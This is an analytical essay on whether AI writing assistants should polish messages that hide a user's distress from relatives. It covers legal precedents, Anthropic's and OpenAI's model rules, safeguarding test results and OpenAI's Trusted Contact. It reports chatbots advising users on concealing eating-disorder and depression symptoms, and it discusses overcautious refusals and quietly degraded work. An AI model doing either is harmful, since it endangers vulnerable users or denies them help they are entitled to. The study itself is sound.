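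Another reply is that a right to do something doesn't include a right to other people's help with it. A friend may decline to write the daughter's white lie to her mother, even though the daughter has a right to send it. This reply is less convincing for a service that a large part of the population uses to write, since people would object if a postal service refused to deliver white lies. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) compared AI to the basic infrastructure of the internet and gave this as a reason for imposing few fixed rules on everyone.

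The table gives a plausible verdict on each premise for six messages.

| Message | Legitimate interest? | Serious loss? | Foreseeable? | Outweighs the user's claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childminder's text without the blackout | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Version C, requested with the full draft | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Sometimes |
| Version B, requested with the full draft | Yes | Possibly | Partly | Rarely |
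| Polished cover letter | Yes | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Calm email to a manager about a day off | Slight | No | No | No |
| Relaxed text to a violent partner | No | No | Often not | No |

The childminder's message meets all four conditions, so the argument succeeds for some messages. Version C would meet them if the mother had to rely on it to make a decision for someone else, such as whether to leave a grandchild with her daughter for the weekend. Otherwise, the best reason to hesitate over Version C is concern for the daughter. People who think lying is always wrong will want a firmer answer, but their objection would apply even if the mother lost nothing.

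### What doctors and lawyers owe to outsiders

Doctors and lawyers have long had to balance the interests of the person they serve against those of people outside the relationship. Doctors keep what patients tell them confidential, with exceptions. The best known comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1976. Prosenjit Poddar, a student, had told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he meant to kill a woman the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and two months later Poddar killed her.

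The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they conclude, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else. That might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. Justice William Clark's dissent raised the same worry about confiding fifty years earlier. He argued that patients who couldn't count on confidentiality would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, which would leave everyone less safe.

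Two years later, a California appeal court considered a case much closer to the daughter's, *Bellah v. Greenson*. The parents of a young woman who had killed herself sued her psychiatrist, arguing among other things that he should have warned them. The court declined to extend the *Tarasoff* duty to patients who are a danger only to themselves. American privacy rules allow but don't require a clinician to alert someone who could prevent a serious and imminent threat, including one to the patient. So the law draws much the same line between harm to others and harm to the person confiding.

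The comparison with *Tarasoff* is imperfect. Breaking a confidence is a much bigger step than declining to write a sentence, so a smaller danger might justify declining. But a therapist has training, knows the patient and can ask questions for an hour, while an assistant may have to judge the danger from a few words.

Lawyers are a closer match because they write to other people on a client's behalf. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer generally has no duty to tell the other side facts that would hurt her client. But she may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to them or help a client commit fraud, and a half-truth can count as a false statement if it is misleading enough. If her client urgently needs to sell his business, she can write a calm, confident letter that gives no hint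 of this, but she can't invent a rival buyer.

The confident letter resembles Version B, and the invented buyer resembles Version C. But a buyer's lawyer knows that the seller's lawyer is not on her side and reads the letter with that in mind. The mother doesn't read her daughter's texts with that suspicion, so she is easier to mislead. She also stands to lose something different. Fraud typically involves tricking people out of money or something else of value, and lawyers have no comparable rule about reassuring a client's mother.

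### Anthropic's rules for Claude

AI developers have begun to publish rules that bear on these questions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. It distinguishes "principals", the people and companies that Claude acts for, from people whose interests Claude should give weight to without acting for them. When Claude translates a conversation, for example, the person who asked for the translation is a principal and the other speaker is not.

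In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but should not represent its interests. In the example, Claude would write for the daughter and consider her mother's interests, but the mother would have no say in the wording.

Claude's standard of honesty is so high that it should not even tell someone it loves a gift it dislikes. But this standard covers only Claude's own sincere assertions. The honesty rules "say nothing about whether Claude should help users" with tasks that involve deception, so they don't stop Claude from drafting a thank-you note for a user who hated her gift. Askell and colleagues leave such tasks to the principles on avoiding harm.

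Applying the harm principles requires judgement about factors such as how likely and severe the harm is, whether it would happen anyway, whether the affected person consented, how vulnerable people are, and whether Claude causes the harm directly or helps someone else cause it. In Version C, the daughter could type the lie herself, which counts in favour of helping, while signs that she is in danger count against it. Her consent covers the risk to her but not any loss to her mother. The example of clearly unacceptable help, assisting someone who is trying to manipulate another person into self-harm, is far more extreme than Version C.

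Askell and colleagues also hold Claude to a higher standard for things it does without being asked. If the daughter asks only for something that "sounds better" and Claude adds "I'm feeling great", it has less excuse than if she had dictated the sentence. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. Granting the childminder's request would seem to break such a code.

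Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", and a phone assistant that replies to the mother unsupervised is arguably interacting with her. It could then draft "I'm feeling great" for the daughter to send but could not send the same sentence on its own. This is odd, since the mother would read the same words either way, but the difference is defensible because in the first case the daughter has read the lie and decided to tell it.

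Askell and colleagues also count excessive caution as a failure. They don't want Claude to refuse reasonable requests because of unlikely harms, assume bad intentions or moralise at people who haven't asked for ethical advice. They also rule out quietly doing a worse job. Claude may decline to write the cheerful version without giving its reasons, but it can't hand over something vaguer and imply that this was the best it could do.

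### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI published its latest Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version rests on five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

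Two of these values could protect a recipient. Minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of what a model does, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, who would include the people who read a message. Honesty would help the recipient less, because Newsroom America describes it as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Like Anthropic's rule, it concerns the model's own conduct, so it mostly doesn't cover a user's text to her mother.

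The example closest to polishing protects the user's privacy from her readers. A woman who told ChatGPT in an earlier conversation that she is pregnant now wants help with a message to her colleagues. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, adds that the message asks them to change the restaurant. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy. KIberblick explains that the Spec's term for this principle is contextual integrity, which means that information suitable for a private answer to the user may be out of place in an email or a shared document.

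That is surely the right result, but the case is easy because the colleagues only need to know where to have lunch. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples teach little about hard cases, because several considerations all support the same answer. A harder example would be a message to a manager who is about to put the woman on a shift handling dangerous chemicals. Even then, the main risk would be to her and her pregnancy, and a model could warn her about it without telling the manager.

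Another passage that Mowshowitz quotes, about a user who might later regret sending an angry email, is more useful for the daughter's case. The model can mention the possible regret and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made, because that would risk paternalism. A daughter who might later regret shutting her mother out is in a similar position, so a model following the Spec could raise the possibility but would have to leave the decision to her.

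The Spec also ranks instructions by who gives them, in what OpenAI calls a chain of command. In the 2025 version, OpenAI acknowledged that harmful instructions create a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm. It said a model should obey unless the request falls into a specific category that calls for refusal or a safer response. Mowshowitz considers the chain of command fundamentally unchanged in the new version. A model would therefore normally fulfill a request for Version B.

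Teenagers get different treatment. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe principles for users aged 13 to 17, added in December 2025, under which the model should refuse to take part in "any efforts to conceal harm". When a credible risk arises, it should encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults. It should therefore not write a text for a fifteen-year-old who wants to stop her mother noticing that she is hurting herself. For this group, the principles reach the same conclusion as the argument, but their purpose is to protect the teenager, and her mother benefits because she can help.

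In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting real-world ties that applies to users of any age. It discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The section mainly covers how the assistant talks to the user, but the same concern applies to an assistant that makes it easy for the user to keep everyone else at a distance.

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended, so these documents are evidence only of what the companies want, and an assistant may write something different.

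### What scale adds

One calm text rarely matters much, but a company that trains an assistant to write calm texts affects millions of them. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same message and looking for the best way to respond to all of them, because Claude's decisions are more like policies than individual choices. They would have Claude decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to harm people, and help with other tasks even if most users had bad intentions, because those tasks could do so little harm.

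Scale strengthens premise 3, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose that one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users has it polish a message to a close relative each week, and that one in 100,000 of those messages prevents a phone call that would have averted a serious harm. No user would have reason to think about such a small risk, but it would mean nine serious harms a week. The company could foresee these harms, although its assistant could never identify the nine messages responsible.

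It does much less for premise 4, because a limit has costs that grow with the number of users too. Suppose that N users make a certain request. Let p be the share of them for whom hiding their distress is dangerous, d the chance that a limit would prevent the harm, B the benefit of preventing it and c the average cost of the limit to each user. The limit does more good than harm if:

N × p × d × B > N × c

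N appears on both sides and cancels out, so whether a limit is justified doesn't depend on the number of users. If p is 2% and d is 10%, the limit helps two users in every thousand, so preventing one harm has to matter more than 500 times as much as the burden on an average user. A question that takes three seconds to answer would easily meet that test, but a refusal might not. If refusals led two users in every thousand to stop confiding, and so to miss help that would have prevented an equally serious harm, the benefit would be cancelled.

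This calculation assumes that each message has separate effects, which isn't always true. A daughter who polishes her texts deprives her own mother of some cues, but if nearly everyone does it, a calm text stops being evidence of how the sender is doing, even when the sender wrote it alone. Honest applicants lost credit for their cover letters in much the same way. No individual's choice causes that loss, so adding up the harm done by each message would miss it. Limits on hiding distress would hardly reverse it, because most of the polishing comes from people who are well. An assistant would have to stop fixing tone for everyone, which would take away a great deal of help to restore a weak cue.

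The strongest reason to be careful about an assistant's default behavior is scale. If a model tends to change "everything feels pointless" to "I've been a bit down" when asked to improve a message, it will do so for thousands of people who never wanted to hide anything. These errors won't average out, because they all understate the user's distress. Correcting the tendency would protect the users' relatives without denying the users anything they asked for.

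The scale of a company's influence is also a reason for restraint. If a friend refuses to help a daughter with a white lie, this affects one family, and she can ask someone else. A company that decided what parents should be able to learn from their children's texts would decide this for millions of families at once, including those in which the parent is the problem, and a mistake would be as widespread as the harm the company was trying to prevent.

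## What an assistant can do short of refusing

An assistant asked to make the daughter's draft calmer has options besides writing Version B or refusing. It can correct the text and leave the tone alone, ask a question, offer a more open draft, mention what a rewrite leaves out, label the message, decline to write one false sentence, or alert someone. Each option interferes more with the daughter's control over her message than the one before, so each needs better evidence that something is wrong.

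### Correcting the text, or asking what it should convey

If the daughter just asks for something that "sounds better", the assistant can fix only the spelling. Her mother then gets Version A and still reads that everything feels pointless. The assistant doesn't have to guess how the daughter is doing, because it would give the same help to a dyslexic user as to a despairing one.

If the daughter wanted a different tone, she will ask again, and the assistant will need another option. Correction also fails if the assistant changes more than it should. Models sometimes alter the meaning of a text when asked to fix its grammar, and telling them to keep the writer's voice helps only partly. Malik and Awan therefore propose assistants that measure how much of a writer's style they preserve, with a "fingerprint budget" that users could set. A check on content would help the mother more. The assistant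 could compare the statements in the draft with those in the rewrite and restore any it had dropped without being asked.

The assistant could also ask the daughter what she would like her mother to know, perhaps offering a choice between keeping the message light and saying that she is having a hard time. She would then decide whether the message sounds calm, and the assistant wouldn't have to guess what she meant by "better".

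Some people disclose a problem only when someone asks. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites interviews with 21 women who had experienced domestic abuse, some of whom told a friend or relative only after that person noticed something was wrong and asked. A question from software may be easier to answer, though it is not the same as a friend's concern. In another study the paper cites, people who believed a virtual interviewer was fully automated were less afraid to disclose things than people who thought they were dealing with a person.

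Nobody seems to have tested this kind of question in a writing tool. If the assistant asked it before every rewrite, users would soon answer without reading it or switch it off. Asking makes more sense when the draft contains something serious that the rewrite would remove. The daughter may still say she wants to keep things light, and the assistant should accept that.

### Offering an honest draft

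Some people hide distress because they can't find a bearable way to mention it. For them, the assistant could write a Version D that mentions it, alongside the calm message: "I can't make Sunday, sorry again. I'm not sleeping and everything feels pointless at the moment. You don't need to fix anything, I just wanted you to know."

Version D states the daughter's despair plainly and tells her mother how to respond, which might ease the daughter's fear of a long phone call. But the assistant made up the last sentence. The daughter may want her mother to come over at once, so the assistant has to present that sentence as a suggestion she can change.

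The assistant can also offer encouragement along with the draft. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who reviewed Sophie Rottenberg's conversations, told NPR that ChatGPT missed an opportunity to tell Rottenberg that many people who felt suicidal have found someone to confide in, even when doing so had seemed "completely impossible".

Researchers have mostly built writing tools for the people who answer a disclosure. In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on posts and replies from a Reddit forum about suicide, using readers' votes as a guide to which replies were supportive. The model can write a reply or improve a person's draft. Paid raters gave replies from an early version an average of 4.36 for empathy, compared with 2.93 for replies by Reddit users. The raters had not written the posts, so their scores don't show that the replies would have helped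 anyone in distress. *PeerPen* (2026) also concerns AI-assisted writing for peer supporters. No comparable tool for the person disclosing seems to have been published, although the same methods could probably produce one.

An honest draft can also go wrong. If the assistant pushes the draft, the daughter may feel that a machine is pressing her to confess. Her mother might respond badly, and Peart and colleagues cite research in which women stopped seeking help after dismissive replies from their doctors. The assistant can't predict how this mother will react, but it can offer the draft once and leave the choice to the daughter.

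### Pointing out what a rewrite hides

If the daughter asks for a calmer message, the assistant can write Version B and add a note that only she sees: "I took out the part where you say everything feels pointless." She gets what she asked for, and nothing goes to her mother without the daughter's approval.

The note is most useful to people who never meant to hide anything. It would alert, for example, a user writing in a second language or someone too rushed to reread the message.

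A user who is hiding something on purpose already knows what the text leaves out. The note may make her reconsider, or it may only make her feel watched. The wording matters, because "this leaves out how you're feeling" describes a change to the text, while "your mother deserves to know" lectures her. Many users will also ignore the note, as they ignore other small print. Its usefulness also depends on the assistant recognising which omission is important, because a user would easily miss that omission in a list of every deleted word.

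### Labelling the message

With all the options so far, the mother knows only what her daughter decides to send. A label such as "written with AI" would give her some information directly. She might then rely less on the calm tone of Version B and call her daughter.

But the same label would appear on Versions A, B and C. Malik and Awan point out that a label like "AI-assisted" shows where a text came from but not whether it still reflects its author's style. The mother also couldn't tell from it whether the assistant had corrected a spelling mistake or removed a sign that her daughter needed help. A more specific label, such as "AI changed the emotional tone", would be more informative, but it would also reveal that the original tone was different, and the daughter may have every right to keep that private.

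Labels also bring the disclosure penalty, which would affect even dyslexic users who had only corrected their spelling. They are also easy to avoid, since the daughter can copy the text into another app. Malik and Awan note that heavily rewritten messages can evade AI-text detectors, so software may not catch the missing label. If honest users keep the label and others remove it, an unlabelled message could look more trustworthy than it is.

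### Declining only the false reassurance

Suppose the daughter pastes in her draft and asks for a message that will convince her mother she is well. The assistant can help with nearly all of this. It can write a light message that cancels the visit and leaves out her health, but decline to write "I'm feeling great". It might tell the daughter that it won't write that line and suggest "I need a quiet day" instead.

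This protects the daughter's privacy and spares her mother the one false statement. It limits the user much less than refusing would, and it fits the earlier conclusion that the user's claims support silence better than lies. The assistant should reserve this approach for cases where the user has made clear that a statement is false and someone may rely on it. Otherwise the assistant would have to question ordinary pleasantries such as "so happy for you!"

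The limit is easy to get around, since the daughter can still type the three words herself. She can also ask repeatedly, as Rottenberg did with her final note. If that fails, she can use another assistant, including one that runs on her own computer and follows no company's policy. She may also feel judged, and the next assistant may never suggest that she talk to anyone.

An assistant that insisted on the truth could endanger a woman who needs to write a false "All fine" while leaving a violent partner. Users should therefore be able to explain why they need a false statement, even though some will invent an explanation.

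### How assistants respond in tests

No published test appears to have asked assistants to turn a despairing draft into a cheerful one. In the closest test, by Peart and colleagues, a scripted user first asks for help replying to a friend who has suggested a weekend away. The user then asks for a photo caption, a recipe and a budget, and mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse along the way, such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well". In some conversations, one sign appears in every fifth message, while in others all five appear together in the 21st.

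Peart and colleagues designed the test with three community mental health support workers. Two of the workers decided what reply they would expect in each case, using a five-level scale. At the lowest level, the assistant doesn't acknowledge the user's distress. At the second it offers only sympathy, at the third it gently suggests support, and at the fourth it firmly tells the user to seek support. At the highest level, it deals with the user's safety before the task. The table gives the share of replies to the 21st message that met the support workers' standard.

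| Model | Signs together | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The standard was demanding because the support workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. At least 94% of every model's replies offered a gentle suggestion or something stronger when the signs appeared together, but the share ranged from 31% for Grok 4.3 to 99% for Claude Opus 5 when the signs were spread out.

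The daughter's draft puts several signs into one message, so most of these models would probably respond to them in some way if she were describing herself to the assistant. But she is writing to her mother, and an assistant may treat her words as text to edit. Peart and colleagues didn't test that situation. They also ran the models without the instructions and safety filters that companies add to their products, and developers have since released newer models.

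They suggest that the gap between developers may come from different guidelines. Anthropic asks Claude to volunteer information that a user would want, while OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec required models never to override what the user asked for. Their data can't show whether this is the cause, but running the same model under each instruction would test it.

Other tests cover direct requests for help hiding symptoms, and the results conflict. Mello-Klein's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes work at Northeastern University in which eight popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, gave unsafe advice after very little prompting, including tips on hiding the symptoms of postpartum depression from doctors. Futurism's *Bad Influence* describes an earlier test in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl unhappy with her appearance,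 and ChatGPT told them how to hide dangerous eating habits from her family.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) reported a more favourable result in *Safer for Whom?* They gave three models with downloadable weights 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum and had Claude grade the answers for seven kinds of risk. The models did best at not helping users conceal symptoms. Only 0.04% of all responses were flat refusals, so an assistant can evidently avoid this harm and still engage with the question.

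But this result may be too favourable. Wang and colleagues chose the questions at random from posts seeking help, whether or not they asked about concealment, so many may have left little room for advice on it. A clinician who graded a sample of the answers rated the risk of concealment higher than Claude had in 25% of cases, the highest rate of such disagreement for any of the seven risks. The clinician saw the answers without the questions, which may explain some of the disagreement. The Northeastern researchers also set out to obtain harmful advice, whereas Wang and colleagues asked each question once. An assistant that does not volunteer ways to hide symptoms may still supply them to someone who persists.

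### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

The most intrusive option is to tell someone that the user may be in danger. OpenAI has offered a version of this to adults since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The user chooses to turn the feature on and names one adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. The feature stays inactive unless they do.
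3. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think there may be a serious safety concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short notice by email, text message or in the app. The notice says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in and links to expert guidance. It contains no chat details or transcripts.

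The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

Suppose the daughter had named her mother as the person to notify while the daughter was well. Her draft about Sunday doesn't mention self-harm, so it might not trigger a notice. But if she had also told ChatGPT that week that she was thinking of ending her life, her mother could receive Version B in the morning and a notice in the afternoon. Her mother would then know to phone despite the calm text, without having read the draft. The assistant could polish the message as requested without slipping a hint into it. If her mother were the wrong person to tell, the daughter could name a friend instead.

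Because the user consents in advance, the objection that an alert overrides her wishes is much weaker, but requiring that consent also limits the feature to people who plan for a crisis. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that users can easily get around the feature by opening another account without a contact. She added that if the chosen person doesn't accept the invitation, the strain on the relationship could make the user feel worse. She also objected that the feature leaves the responsibility with the user. She called it a small step in the right direction, but would prefer companies to work with crisis services such as 988, perhaps by having a trained person join the conversation.

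A user must also know that the feature exists. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter and several other users had never received a notice about it, and a colleague who opened a new account didn't see one either. When the colleague asked ChatGPT's voice mode about the feature, it suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature didn't yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone typing about suicidal thoughts. Wilcox thought it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency.

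Some people at risk want such a feature. In focus groups held by Whiteside's organisation, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts liked the idea of choosing a contact while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, expected more reluctance from people who have never told anyone. They often believe they are a burden, and she doubted a bot could help them overcome that belief.

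OpenAI told NPR in August that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. It gave none for the September article either, and none appear to have been published since, so nobody outside the company can tell how many people use the feature, how many notices it sends or how often those notices are right.

### Why a doubtful warning can justify a question but not an alert

An invented example shows how much the last of those figures matters. Suppose one polishing request in 1,000 hides serious distress, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the others. The table shows the results for 100,000 requests.

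| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides serious distress | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Does not | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

The chance that a flagged request really hides serious distress is:

90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

The detector raises about 55 false alarms for each true one, even though it sounds accurate, because harmless requests are so much more common that 5% of them far outnumber the 90 real cases.

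If the assistant responds to each flag with a gentle question, 4,995 people answer a question they didn't need. At three seconds each, this takes about four hours in total. If one in ten of the 90 distressed users then tells someone, nine people have a chance of help they might not otherwise have had. That seems worthwhile, provided the question is optional and wouldn't offend someone who is fine. "Do you want to keep this light, or tell her how you're doing?" meets that standard, but "Are you thinking of harming yourself?" doesn't, unless the user has given a reason to ask.

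Even a gentle question can become a nuisance. At these rates, someone who polishes five messages a day would get the question about once every four days. An assistant could ask less often by not repeating the question for the same reader after the user has answered.

If the assistant instead alerted the reader each time, 4,995 families would hear that a relative might be in danger when she was not. Some would panic, and some users would never confide in the assistant again. Contacts would also learn that the alerts were nearly always wrong, so they might ignore a correct one. Even a correct alert can harm the user if it reaches a controlling relative.

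Human review would make the alerts more accurate, but most could still be false. If reviewers approved 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, they would send 81 true alerts and about 250 false ones, so only about a quarter would be correct. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the detector's when both judge the same words. The reviewers would also have to read 5,085 private drafts. Trained people miss cases too. Peart and colleagues cite a British inquiry into 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk.

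The other remedy is a stricter detector. If it still caught 90% of real cases, it could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of the rest for half of its flags to be right. Trusted Contact can aim for something like this because it detects talk of self-harm, a much clearer sign than a request for a calmer tone. But it may miss a statement like "everything feels pointless".

A system can also be so strict that it misses people who speak plainly. Trusted Contact builds on OpenAI's safety alerts for the parents of teenage users. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested those alerts with 450 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Psychiatrists had already judged that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, but parents' accounts received only two alerts. OpenAI replied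 that much of the testing came before the full launch and that linking a parent's account can take several hours. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours. Two out of 251 is not a fair detection rate, because a prompt can warrant a helpline number without warranting an alert, but it is still very far from the 90% in the example.

Detectors may also respond to the wrong things. In *Please Reach Out*, Rosellini and Mueller (2026) gave eight models 840 prompts describing depression and anxiety at four levels of severity. The models referred users to human help far more often for mild symptoms than for none, but differed widely in how they reacted as symptoms got worse. A model that responds to a bad night's sleep much as it does to despair will raise many false alarms. Wang and colleagues found that models gave safer answers to users who described themselves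 as thin than to heavier users who asked the same questions, a difference of about 15 to 25 points out of 100. The models also gave somewhat safer answers to women than to men, and to White users than to Black or Asian users.

An alert that depends on who seems vulnerable could miss people who don't fit the stereotype. Peart and colleagues propose an optional mode in which the assistant tells the user what it will store, then watches for signs of distress across conversations. Users would at least be able to choose whether to be monitored, but the assistant would make the same errors. Asking the user about a serious statement that has disappeared from a draft takes less guesswork, because the assistant only has to compare two texts and doesn't have to decide what kind of person wrote them.
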